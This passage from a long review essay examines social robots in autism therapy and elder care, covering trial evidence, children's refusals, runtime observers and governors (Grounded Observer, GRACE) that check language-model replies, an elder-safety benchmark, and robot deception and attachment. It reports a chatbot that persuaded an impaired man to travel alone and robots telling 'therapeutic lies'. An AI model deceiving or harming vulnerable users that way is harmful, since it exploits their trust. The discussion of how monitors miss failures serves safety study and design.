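| Joint attention | no significant improvement |

These are fairly large effects, but they don't compare the robot with the human. They also include any progress the children would have made anyway, since every child received treatment. The group with human therapists started out ahead in joint attention. Scores for the severity of autism symptoms fell in both groups, but those tests covered only six children treated by humans and five treated with the robot.

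The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the treatments are equally good. With 27 children in two roughly equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either treatment.

HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026) reports on two later, larger randomised trials that Daniel David, a DREAM partner in Cluj-Napoca, and his colleagues published in December 2025. In the first, with 69 children whose average age was 4.4, twelve sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic led to outcomes equivalent to those of conventional treatment and significantly higher engagement. The second, with 63 children whose average age was 5.9, used a simpler set-up suitable for schools or homes and found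 equivalent outcomes over five sessions.

These trials are much better evidence than the earlier ones, but the same calculation for 69 children gives about 0.7 standard deviations, so a moderate difference could still go undetected. Five sessions are also very few, and two treatments that both achieve little in that time would appear equally effective.

DREAM's *Robot Ethics Manual* (2015) predicted that children would learn more slowly without the robot. The later trials don't support this, so the case for the robot now rests mainly on engagement and on saving therapists' time. David and colleagues mention reducing the human workload, but the more closely a therapist supervises, the less time the robot saves. A fair comparison would therefore report the hours of adult attention each treatment needs as well as the children's scores.

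Other research suggests that whether a robot helps depends on the child and on how the therapist uses it. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a 73-child trial by van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues, in which the same behavioural treatment improved social communication more with a robot than without one. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues summarise a trial by Zheng and colleagues with 20 children aged roughly one and a half to three, in which some patterns of performance improved and others got worse. The trial's conclusion was that robots may not suit every young autistic child.

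In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati reviewed 304 studies from 2001 to 2024 and found a shift from short laboratory sessions to longer, more autonomous use in everyday settings. When a robot trains someone at home without a therapist, nobody is there to veto its next action.

### What parents and therapists accepted

DREAM surveyed 416 people in several European countries about robots in autism therapy. About 40% of those who gave complete answers were parents of autistic children, therapists or teachers. DREAM's *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* (2017) reports that 85% found using social robots in such therapy ethically acceptable. Only 26% accepted robots that replace therapists, and 44% objected. Many respondents preferred a remote-controlled robot to a fully automated one.

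This looks very different from a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, in which 60% of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and people with disabilities. Part of the gap may come from the question, since assisting a therapist is different from looking after a child. The sample also matters, because DREAM recruited people through autism organisations and lists of past research participants. It also showed them a one-minute video of social robots. Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children*, still considered acceptance unclear because of weaknesses in the existing studies.

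The survey supports supervision, but less clearly supports the choice of Nao, a humanoid robot. Only 55% of respondents accepted robots that look like humans, compared with 74% for robots that look like animals.

The ethicists also held a small public discussion in Leicester, where participants were more worried than the parents interviewed earlier. One concern was that somebody might be controlling the robot without the user's knowledge.

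### Autism as a deficit

The white book goes further and questions the view of autism behind much robot therapy. The ethics team, led by Kathleen Richardson and Mark Coeckelbergh of De Montfort University, wrote it without seeking the agreement of the whole DREAM consortium. The team traces the case for robots partly to psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who describes autistic people as strongly drawn to systems and weak at empathy. Roboticists concluded that a machine with a few human features would suit autistic children better than a person would.

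The ethicists object that this account reduces very different people to a shared list of things they lack. They quote a computer scientist who wrote in 2013 that "almost all robots are autistic; very few humans are", and ask what such language implies about autistic people. The account also makes a social norm look like a medical fact. Eye contact, for example, is polite in some cultures and disrespectful in others. One autistic adult went to a support group wearing a T-shirt that said eye contact is overrated. Some autistic adults see autism as part of their identity and reject attempts to cure it.

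The ethicists favour the social model of disability, which attributes much of a disabled person's difficulty to how society treats difference. They don't adopt its most extreme form, in which all disability is a social construction, and they accept that autistic people face real difficulties.

Their interviews with parents also complicate the criticism. DREAM's exercises come from applied behaviour analysis, which breaks skills into small steps and rewards correct responses, sometimes for up to 40 hours a week. Some parents called the method robotic or doubted that children would use their new skills outside the sessions. But every parent wanted more therapy for their child, and one had sought seven or eight hours a day. A parent could reasonably reply to the ethicists that learning to take turns lets a child play with her brother, whichever theory of autism is right.

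A defender of the project could argue that a treatment can work even if the theory behind it is wrong, so if children learn from a robot, it hardly matters whether Baron-Cohen is right about empathy. This is a good reply to the complaint about theory, but it doesn't settle what to measure. The trials measured success by correct imitation, gaze in the right direction and lower symptom scores, so they can't show whether the children valued these changes.

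The parents' enthusiasm is also limited evidence. Many had waited years for a diagnosis and struggled to get any help, and people in that position may accept whatever is offered. The ethicists interviewed twelve parents and only two autistic children, although they also attended a social group for autistic adults. The criticism seems to be a stronger argument for giving autistic people a say in the goals of therapy than against teaching social skills at all.

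### When the child says no

A therapy that rewards children for doing as they are told may also teach them that refusing doesn't work. Esteban and colleagues say that an ethical robot should not persist when a child refuses to cooperate. The deliberative layer makes this difficult because a child who looks away to stop the session can seem the same as one who has heard a noise in the corridor. The robot tries to win back the child's attention in both cases, so it may respond to a refusal by trying harder.

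The sensors are also least reliable at this point. If the child turns her back to the table, the system can't estimate her gaze, and if she clings to the therapist, it may lose track of her joints. The English-only speech recognition wouldn't recognize a Romanian child's "nu" ("no").

DREAM's manual recommends a period of play first, to let the child get used to the robot. In an earlier study with Probo, this lasted about ten minutes. The manual also says that a child who shows increased distress should be allowed to leave and that families should be able to withdraw at any point. These are sound rules, but a child who calmly wants to stop should also be allowed to leave, and therapists should respond to a quiet refusal before it turns into crying.

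Therapy would be impossible if the robot stopped every time a child turned away, and human therapists also encourage reluctant children. A workable rule might let the robot try to regain a child's attention once or twice, then switch to neutral behaviour until the therapist decides what to do. The robot should do the same whenever its software loses track of the child. This rule needs little more than a counter and a timer, so it would be a realistic first version of the alarm that DREAM postponed.

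Children also need a way to refuse that doesn't depend on speech or on software reading their faces. One mother told DREAM's ethicists that she had photographed everything around her and laminated the pictures to give her and her son some basic symbols to communicate with. A "stop" picture on the table or the turn-taking touchscreen would apply the same idea, but it would help only if the robot stopped every time, including when the child was just testing it.

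The project also debated whether the therapist should overrule the robot openly or secretly, for example with a code word. A hidden correction keeps the game going and preserves the impression that the robot acts by itself. After a child refuses, though, an open correction seems better. If the therapist says "she doesn't want to, so we're stopping", the child sees that her refusal worked and that adults can correct the robot.

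Refusals should count in the results as well, and the manual recommends including children who show no interest in the robot. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials with samples of 6 to 45 people, describes one trial that excluded six children because they refused the tasks. Excluding six children from a sample that small can change the conclusion. For example, if 15 of 20 participants improve, the success rate is 75%. If another six refused and the researchers count them as not helped, the rate falls to 15 of 26, or 58%. A clinician needs the second figure because she can't know in advance which children will refuse.

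## Runtime limits on robots that use language models

Robots that talk through a language model often work in homes and schools with no therapist there to veto what they say. Runtime limits are checks that a program applies during the conversation, before the robot speaks.

### Scripts, prompts and drift

Before language models, designers wrote the robot's side of the conversation themselves. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) describes an early agent by Bickmore and Cassell that used small talk to build trust. It followed predefined scripts, was largely controlled by a hidden person, and mostly ignored what users said. Scripts that do respond to users quickly become enormous. If a script distinguishes five kinds of reply at each of ten turns, its author has to plan for $5^{10}$ conversations, or nearly ten million. Some later systems kept the script manageable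 by matching each remark to a stock answer, with no record of what came before. A robot that works this way can't distinguish a user's first complaint about loneliness from her tenth.

A language model can respond to any input, so coverage is no longer the problem. The obvious way to limit its responses is to give it instructions in an initial prompt. Ramnauth and colleagues tested how well this works for small talk. Three volunteers held 150 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, each prompted to act as a friendly companion making casual small talk. Two research assistants then rated 1,547 responses on five-point scales without knowing which came from a model.

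| Average rating (1 to 5) | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wordiness | 4.55 | 1.23 |
| Specific detail | 4.54 | 1.66 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 4.56 |
| Positive tone | 3.02 | 2.99 |

The models also got worse with each response, becoming about 0.1 points wordier, 0.11 points more specific and 0.1 points less coherent. Over ten responses, that adds up to about a point on each scale, although the change from one response to the next is too small to stand out. Tone didn't change, so a filter for rude or negative language would not have detected the decline.

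The study also found what it calls emotional loops, which could do more harm than too much detail about the weather. When a volunteer mentioned being stressed, the model replied with sympathy and a question about what else was adding to the stress. The volunteer felt that it was leading the conversation "down a rabbit hole". Twenty such questions in an evening could keep a depressed person focused on her worst thoughts, but a check on single sentences would miss the problem because each question is kind on its own.

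The figures are based on only three volunteers and on models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how fast a current model drifts. Ramnauth and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that better models make runtime limits more necessary, because a more capable model has more ways to go wrong. But such a model may also follow its instructions for longer, and their studies don't measure which effect is bigger.

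### How the Grounded Observer decides

Their answer to drift is the Grounded Observer, which handles each reply like this:

1. The base model, which plays the part of the base controller, proposes a reply. The designers assume nothing about whether the reply is acceptable.
2. Feature extractors turn the reply and the conversation so far into labels or numbers, such as the reply's length, the user's apparent frustration, or how often the robot has repeated a prompt. An extractor can be a neural network or a simple list of keywords.
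3. Constraints called overlays compare these features with stated limits. In the deployments, an overlay could describe what was wrong with a reply and score how far it was from the limit.
4. Each overlay has a strictness setting, called its rigidity, which determines how large a deviation the observer tolerates.
5. The observer releases the reply or sends it back with an explanation, and the base model tries again. The designers can cap the number of attempts and have the robot then use a prepared fallback.

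An overlay may forbid something, steer the model from one kind of reply to another, or encourage something under certain conditions. Designers can add or change an overlay without retraining the base model. The Parkinson's mediator could say only what its designers had written, but with overlays, designers write the tests and the model generates the sentences.

In its ideal form, the set of admissible actions in state $s_t$ is

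$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} \mid f(s_t, a, \xi) \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \ \text{for every } \xi \in \Xi \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains every action the robot could take, $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ contains the acceptable conversation states, and $\Xi$ covers everything outside the robot's control, especially the user's reactions. An action is admissible if the conversation stays acceptable afterwards however the user reacts.

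Taken literally, this is too strict for conversation. A person in distress might react badly to any sentence, and to silence as well, so the set would often be empty. Nobody knows the function $f$ for a human being anyway. The observer therefore works with its own estimate of the set, $\mathcal{A}^{O}_{\text{safe}}$, and changes the base model's probabilities $\pi$ to

$$\pi^{O}(a \mid s_t) \propto \pi(a \mid s_t) \cdot \mathbf{1}\{a \in \mathcal{A}^{O}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)\}$$

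The last factor is 1 for an admissible action and 0 for any other, so the filter removes inadmissible actions without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. For example, if the base model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the observer rejects the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Ramnauth and colleagues illustrate the strictness setting with an overlay for empathy. When the user's estimated frustration is high (0.82 in the example), the reply needs an empathy score $e$ of at least 0.50. The deviation is $\delta = 0.50 - e$, and the observer releases the reply if $\delta$ is no larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$. A stricter overlay has a smaller tolerance.

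| Empathy score | Deviation | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | released, perhaps with advice to acknowledge the frustration more | rejected |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | rejected | rejected |

A tolerance of 0.05 lets through every reply that scores 0.45 or higher, so a designer could release the same replies by lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. The tolerance is still useful because the observer can send the model advice about replies that score between 0.45 and 0.50 without making the user wait for a new reply.

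The strict setting makes sense only if the extractor can reliably tell 0.47 from 0.49, and it's doubtful that any program measures empathy that finely. Regeneration also favours responses that the extractor scores highly. If "I'm so sorry to hear that" scores well, the robot will tend to repeat it, and a frustrated user may find the third apology more annoying than none. An overlay against repetition could prevent this if the designers anticipated the problem.

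The observer can also reject a reply that passes every overlay if it has little confidence in its judgement. Ramnauth and colleagues also propose a lookahead, which they haven't yet added. In their example, a user says that nobody would care if he disappeared, and the model suggests that he rest and think about it tomorrow. The reply is polite and mentions nothing forbidden. A second copy of the model could simulate what the user might say next, find that many of these conversations end in a crisis, and reject the reply. This lookahead is a consequence engine for conversation and has the same weakness as the others, since the simulated user is only a language model's guess about a person.

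### Small talk and practice at home

In the small-talk system, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies and another instance of GPT observed them. The overlays covered brevity, tone, specificity, coherence and the motive behind a reply, such as giving unrequested help, and each allowed small deviations. Ramnauth and colleagues report that the observer kept conversations stable, while a carefully written prompt alone did not prevent drift.

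Putting the system into a robot made some failures worse. A long answer that people tolerate in a chat window is awkward from a robot that is looking at them. Participants also noticed when the robot's friendly gaze didn't match its words. Delays were less of a problem than one might expect. When the observer made the model rewrite a reply, people sometimes took the delay for a thoughtful pause.

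Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025), in *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, tested an autonomous Jibo, a small social robot, in the homes of autistic adults for a week. The robot held several short conversations with participants during a daily time window they chose, and commented on their social skills after each one. Participants enjoyed the training, considered the robot valuable for practice, and made notable progress in starting conversations and making eye contact.

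A week is too short to show whether the progress lasts, and without a comparison with the same robot minus the observer, it is unclear what the observer contributed. Eye contact is a debatable measure of success, as DREAM's ethicists pointed out, though adults are better able than small children to decide whether they want to practise it.

This system needed stricter overlays than small talk did because it commented on what its users found difficult. Some overlays prohibited abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language, and allowed more variation in pacing and repetition. Others kept the feedback respectful and the robot in its role as a training partner. Without such limits, the robot could gradually have become a friend or an unqualified counsellor.

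The robot also had to decide whether to speak. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier distinguished real conversation from a television. If several people were present and seemed to be talking, the robot skipped the session. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that inaction was often the most important safety behaviour. Someone practising small talk may not want a robot to correct him in front of a visitor, and rules about the robot's wording can't prevent that, because the mistake is starting the session in the first place.

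In the formula, $\mathcal{A}$ therefore has to include saying nothing. Language models normally answer every message, so designers have to add the option to stay silent outside the model.

### A robot in a school's calming room

Many schools have a room where staff take children who are overwhelmed by anger or panic. RESET, short for "Robot-Enhanced Social Emotional Therapy", put a robot in one of these rooms for a month. The school taught children from kindergarten to fifth grade, some with autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. The robot worked autonomously and could offer small talk, breathing exercises, activities for exploring the surroundings, drawing and storytelling.

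The aim was to help children recover faster and miss less teaching, so the designers wanted interactions to be short. Not trying to maximise engagement is unusual for a social robot, and probably healthy. The 2026 paper uses RESET to explain the design and gives no recovery times.

RESET had observers at two levels. Each activity had its own observer and matching overlays, so when a child was drawing, for example, the robot was allowed to encourage her but not instruct her. A higher-level observer decided whether to start an activity, switch to another, stop or stay silent. If a child became fixated on one topic, this observer could replace conversation with breathing exercises, and if she repeatedly refused to respond, it could stop prompting her.

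Templates supplied the content of the activities, so the observers mostly controlled timing. They relied on signals such as a long silence, repeated refusal or rapid changes of topic. RESET is therefore better evidence about when a robot should speak than about how to restrain a language model that can generate any text.

Silence was often the safest choice here too, but for a different reason than in the home. An open question that a calm child can enjoy may prolong an overwhelmed child's distress, because she has to take it in and find an answer. It may be better for the robot to use a shorter sentence, speak more slowly or say nothing. Language models do nearly the opposite by default because developers train them to be informative and responsive.

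At other times, the robot had to interrupt. When a child keeps returning to the same upsetting topic, polite follow-up questions keep the child on it. The robot could cut in, end the conversation or move to another activity. Ramnauth and colleagues call this a "protective override", in which the robot breaks a social convention to prevent something worse.

Having the robot interrupt a child who repeats a topic is defensible, but there is a serious risk that it will intervene when it should not. Some children may repeat a topic because it calms them, and interrupting them would take that comfort away. The software detects the repetition but not the reason for it. An aide who knows the child might know the reason, so a sensible version would let staff switch interruption on or off for each pupil. Ramnauth and colleagues say that staff need to be able to audit and override the robot.

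Delays also mattered more than they did in small talk. A late reply can seem dismissive to an upset child and make things worse, and every regeneration delays the reply further. After one failed attempt, a short prepared sentence may well be better than a more suitable one that arrives four seconds later.

### How much protection an observer gives

Ramnauth and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, partly because it is hard to assess what is happening in a home when there is background noise, people are partly out of view or relatives interrupt. If the observer misses a user's distress, nothing signals that the empathy overlay was not applied. The overlays may also be incomplete or wrong.

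Small error rates add up over long use. As an illustration, suppose that 1% of a model's replies are unacceptable, that the observer catches 90% of these, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one unacceptable reply getting through in $n$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.10)^n$$

For a companion robot that replies 41 times a day, the average number of daily interactions with ElliQ in New York, the chance of at least one failure is about 4% a day with the observer and 34% without it. Over 30 days, the chance with the observer is about 71%. An observer like this is well worth having, but a user who lives with the robot should still expect occasional failures.

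The errors probably aren't independent either. In the small-talk system, the writer and the observer were both GPT models, so if one doesn't recognise that a remark is condescending, the other may not either. A rule-based extractor or a model from another developer would make the second check more independent.

Ramnauth and colleagues also present the deployments as evidence that such a system can run with real users, not as proof that the observer performs best or beats other techniques in a controlled comparison. A fairer test would be straightforward, at least for small talk. Researchers could run the same base model and a good prompt with and without the observer, add a newer model with only the prompt, and ask people to rate whole conversations without knowing which system produced them.

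### GRACE and the therapy assistant

The Grounded Observer tests a reply after the model has proposed it. GRACE, the governor mentioned earlier, starts with the moral question. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object that most AI systems mix what they are trying to achieve with what they may do in a single opaque process. GRACE splits this process into three modules:

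- The Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible. It uses explicit rules of the form "this fact is a reason for that kind of action", and some rules outrank others.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the language model or other AI system. It receives the list of permissible kinds of action and chooses a specific action.
- The Guard checks whether that action belongs to a permissible kind, and blocks it if it doesn't.

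When the system acts wrongly, a Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects it and gives the reason. The Moral Module then revises its rules.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant, though they stress that they aren't recommending AI therapy. The assistant starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the assistant protects it and does nothing to help him. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable harm, and the Moral Module adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above the privacy rule.

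In the next case, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule to report harm now conflicts with the rule to follow his wishes, and neither has priority. The Moral Module permits both options, and the Decision-Making Module has to choose. If it chooses to phone for help, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

People can trace each decision, so a clinician could see exactly why the assistant failed the first patient and correct the rule. GRACE can also instruct the model to report a danger, which a filter that only blocks outputs can't do.

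But in the example, the correction arrives only after a patient in danger has received no help, so a clinic would need to run many invented cases before admitting a real patient. The module whose reasoning is least transparent also makes the hardest moral choice in the example, whether to respect the man's wish or try to prevent his suicide. Jahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because a language model can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work. A clinic would probably still want to rank the two rules in advance, which GRACE allows.

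GRACE also depends on recognising the facts that trigger its rules. "I will hurt myself" is easy to recognise, but the man's remark that nobody would care if he disappeared might never trigger the rule about foreseeable harm. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one of which uses language models. They have yet to evaluate the full design, and plan to measure its reliability, how much it reduces performance and how well it incorporates advice from real overseers.

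### Tests and incidents involving older users

General safety filters look for things like hate speech or requests for weapons, but many risks to older people arise from ordinary questions. Instructions for repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark may be fine for a 30-year-old but dangerous for someone who falls easily. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 types of risk like this and presents a test set of 10,404 prompts and responses.

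Fan and colleagues gave 500 risky prompts to each of ten models. A response counted as safe only if it mentioned the age-related risk and avoided enabling the harm, for example by suggesting a safer alternative. A response that did neither counted as a complete failure. The researchers then added a safeguard that analyses each prompt and gives the model specific guidance before it answers. The table shows six of the ten models.

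| Model | Safe responses | Complete failures | Safe responses with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 3.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 13.6% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 15.4% | 88.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 13.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 17.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 28.2% | 72.0% |

The choice of base model matters about as much as the safeguard, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better without the safeguard than Gemini 2.5 Flash did with it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

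Many of the failures involved risks that the model could detect. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95.2% of the prompts when Fan and colleagues asked it only whether they were risky, but it responded safely to only 45%. This supports using an observer, because a separate check can catch risks that the model can detect but doesn't act on. It also suggests that designers' instructions fall short partly because they are written once, at the start. The safeguard also uses instructions, but it writes new ones when it detects a risk.

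Existing moderation filters caught only 5.7% to 38% of the risky prompts. After Fan and colleagues trained one of them on their data, it caught 96.3% but wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe prompts. Half of the test prompts were risky, far more than in ordinary use. If 2% of a user's messages were risky, roughly two in three of the trained filter's warnings would be unnecessary.

The scoring behind the headline figures is also stricter than it appears. Most of GPT-5.1's failures were partial, and a response could fail for giving safe advice without mentioning the user's age or frailty. Many older people would prefer that response. Fan and colleagues recognise the danger of patronising people and restricting their autonomy, but their test contains only risky prompts, so it can't penalise a model for giving unnecessary warnings. The test also uses single messages, so it can't detect drift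 over a conversation. Models from the GPT and Gemini families, both of which were being tested, made the initial judgements, although researchers settled their disagreements.

Safety research on children began earlier. Fan and colleagues cite research that found failures in filters meant for children, and two sets of safety tests from 2025, Safe-Child-LLM and YouthSafe. A good score on tests for older users wouldn't show that a toy is safe for children, since a child is unlikely to ask about estate planning or drug interactions and may believe whatever the toy says.

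Older people have reported milder problems with a physical robot. *LLM-enhanced Interactions in Human-Robot Collaborative Drawing with Older Adults* (Bossema, Ben Allouch and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-week drawing course for 18 people aged 65 and over, four of whom had mild cognitive impairment. A robot arm used a language model in the last three weeks and also commented aloud on their drawings in the final two. Participants liked talking with it but said its feedback sometimes missed the context or their aims. They preferred to act as curators and decide which of its suggestions to use, which is a good safeguard for people who can judge the suggestions.

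The most serious cases so far involve chatbots without a robot body. Fan and colleagues analysed 25 reports of AI-related harm to older adults, including financial exploitation through chatbots and medical emergencies after AI health advice. In 2025, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died after a chatbot that acted as his romantic partner persuaded him to travel alone. A filter that checks one message at a time would probably not block an invitation to visit, because the sentence is ordinary. A limit on the chatbot's role, like the one in the home-training robot, could have applied from the first romantic message, without software having to detect his impairment.

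## Deception, attachment and the loss of human care

The 76-year-old man set out on his journey because he thought he had a relationship with a chatbot. Some of the oldest objections to care robots concern such relationships, and they would still apply to a robot that had passed an ethical check on everything it said and did.

### The Sparrows' argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, made the best-known case against robot companions for older people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines*, argue roughly as follows:

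1. A robot can't really care about anyone, partly because it doesn't share the human frailties that make tears or a held hand an appropriate response.
2. When people feel loved by a robot and are happier for it, this is mostly because they believe, consciously or not, that it has feelings.
3. Most people want to be cared for, not just to believe that they are.
4. So the robot doesn't give people what they want, however happy they feel, and anyone who intends to create the false belief wrongs them.

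The third step relies on Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user the convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel. The Sparrows would presumably not object to a robot capable of real friendship, but they think such a robot is very unlikely.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. A woman who says good night to her ElliQ may know that it is a machine, just as someone who cries over a novel knows that the heroine never existed. If she is playing along, nobody has deceived her. The Sparrows accept that people can enjoy a robot without illusions, but they expect little lasting benefit and compare it to an interesting view from the window.

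They also wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could simulate emotion well enough to interest a normal adult for more than a few hours. ElliQ's heavy use has made that claim out of date, and Sparrow's later paper *Robots in aged care* allows that pessimistic forecasts of robots' abilities may turn out wrong. But heavy use doesn't refute the second step, since people might keep talking to a robot because they are deceived about it.

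Playing along also requires the ability to tell the game from reality, and someone with dementia may mistake a robot seal for a live animal. In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people. They found indications that some benefits, such as lower stress or more conversation with relatives, may be easier to achieve if carers accept some deception. They list whether the benefits justify the deception as an unsettled question. The review describes arguments without weighing them, so it doesn't settle what a nursing home should do. They also warn that much of the debate rests on speculative hopes and fears.

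### False statements and simulated feelings

Carers sometimes lie to people with dementia for their own good. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) gives the example of a person who asks where a dead parent is and is told "they'll come tomorrow". Carers use such "therapeutic lies" to calm people, to get them to take medicine or to avoid long explanations. Better language models make it easier for robots to tell such lies too.

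An architecture could handle this kind of deception fairly well, because a false statement is a single action that a program can check. HERA's principle of double effect would forbid the lie, since the false belief is the means of calming the resident. An observer could also compare replies with her records, if someone has recorded that her mother is dead. The robot could avoid both lying and breaking the news again by asking her what her mother was like. If she insists on an answer, the designers still need a policy on whether the robot should tell her, and a nurse or relative who knows her is probably a better judge of that.

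Simulated feeling is harder to control. A filter can block a false claim such as "I missed you", but a robot that lowers its head and speaks more slowly when a widow mentions her husband makes no claim to block. She may conclude that the robot is sad for her, even if its designers only wanted to make the conversation more pleasant. The ethical module could tone down these displays, but a flat, cheerful voice might hurt her more. An architecture can therefore reduce this kind of deception, but can't remove it from a robot that is meant to seem warm.

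### Surveys on deceiving an older adult and a child

Chen, Surendran and colleagues surveyed 100 members of the public in January 2020 and 22 ethics experts the following month about when deception is acceptable (*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2022). The group, which includes Ronald Arkin, wants to build an architecture that can switch between ethical frameworks.

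Members of the public and experts considered the same two scenarios. In the first, an older adult gets frustrated while sorting pills, and the question is whether it is acceptable to deceive them to keep them engaged. In the second, a child is losing at Connect Four, and an adult or a robot could let the child win by playing badly or by ignoring a broken rule. Members of the public gave their own opinions. The experts answered according to five ethical theories and could also say they were uncertain.

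Chen and colleagues tested whether people treated the two scenarios differently. The table gives the p-values, which show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a value below 0.05 significant.

| Basis for the answers | One mistake each | Half the pills wrong, five games lost |
|---|---|---|
| The public's own views | 0.055 | below 0.001 |
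| Utilitarianism | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Social justice theory | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.008 |

Wherever the answers differed significantly, respondents were less accepting of deceiving the older adult. That makes sense, because false encouragement may leave the wrong pills in the box, while the child only wins a game. But the scenarios differ in the person's age and the kind of deception as well as the risk, so we can't conclude from the surveys that risk explains the answers.

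The expert results also depend on very few people. The test uses only respondents who gave different answers in the two scenarios. If there are $n$ of them and they all lean the same way, the exact version of the test gives

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.03125 with $n = 6$ and 0.125 with $n = 4$. The published value for ethics of care in the first column is 0.03125, so that result is based on six experts. Social justice theory may have missed significance because too few experts gave usable answers, rather than because it is more tolerant of lying about pills. Chen and colleagues left out the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the experts' responses on pill sorting and 38% on the game.

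A governor could easily apply the distinction that respondents made. One rule would forbid false reassurance whenever a mistake could injure someone, and another would let the robot deliberately lose at Connect Four. For the badly sorted pills, most of the theories supported the same response, so the robot might not need to choose between them. However, the p-values don't show what share of people would accept either deception. Both scenarios also concern what the robot says or does in a task, so they don't show what people think of a robot that acts as if it were fond of them.

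### An emotive robot in two retirement villages

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied simulated feeling directly. A humanoid Pepper robot visited two retirement villages and told residents about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks.

The emotive version of Pepper raised its pitch, talked faster and lifted its chin for happy content, and did the opposite for sad content, while the neutral version made none of these changes. Ten participants had four sessions with each version, some starting with one and some with the other, and a control group of four met only the neutral Pepper. The analysis covered these 14 people, aged 61 to 90. An experimenter out of sight prompted the robot to continue, so participants may also have misjudged how independently it was acting.

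The ten who met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the control group did (p = 0.046), but they rated it about the same after the emotive sessions as after the neutral ones. The second comparison is more informative because the same people judged both versions, although those who saw the emotive Pepper first may have carried that impression over to their ratings of the neutral one.

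The first result could easily be a fluke. The questionnaires measured 13 aspects of how people accepted and perceived the robot. If the emotive behaviour had no effect on any of them, and the 13 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 49\%$$

With only 14 people, the study could also have missed a real effect, so it leaves the question open.

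Attachment was mostly low to medium and didn't grow over time, although van Maris and colleagues had expected it to. The two exceptions were both in the group that met the emotive robot. They averaged about 4 on a five-point scale at the first measurement, after the fourth session, and stayed that high.

After the last session, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Eleven participants said no, mostly because they thought of it as a machine or a tool. Since nine participants would have liked to use one every day, this supports the idea that people can enjoy a robot without illusions. The other three called it deceptive but found that acceptable, because a robot without any emotion would have been unpleasant. These three included the two highly attached participants, who could see the pretence, at least once someone had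 explained it, and were attached anyway. So telling users that the robot has no feelings may protect them from a false belief but not from the pain of losing the robot.

The results provide little evidence about the people critics worry about most. The eight short sessions totaled about an hour and consisted entirely of scripted teaching. Thirteen participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely. Someone who lives alone and talks to a robot all day could respond very differently.

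An architecture could limit attachment by shortening conversations, toning down displays of affection, or alerting a carer when use rises sharply. But it would need to measure attachment, and even a questionnaire may not do this well. In a study by Van Maris and colleagues, four or five participants (the paper gives both "four" and 36%) said that they would miss the robot Pepper, and two of them had scored low on attachment. The researchers suggest that they would miss the visits and the novelty more than the robot. Some attachment may also be useful, because people are more likely to do exercises with a robot they like. A module can therefore reduce the risk, but someone still has to decide how much attachment is acceptable.

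### A pilot on mild cognitive impairment

People with mild cognitive impairment have a greater decline in memory or thinking than is normal for their age. A robot could remind them of things and keep them company at home, but they may find it harder to remember that the robot is a machine.

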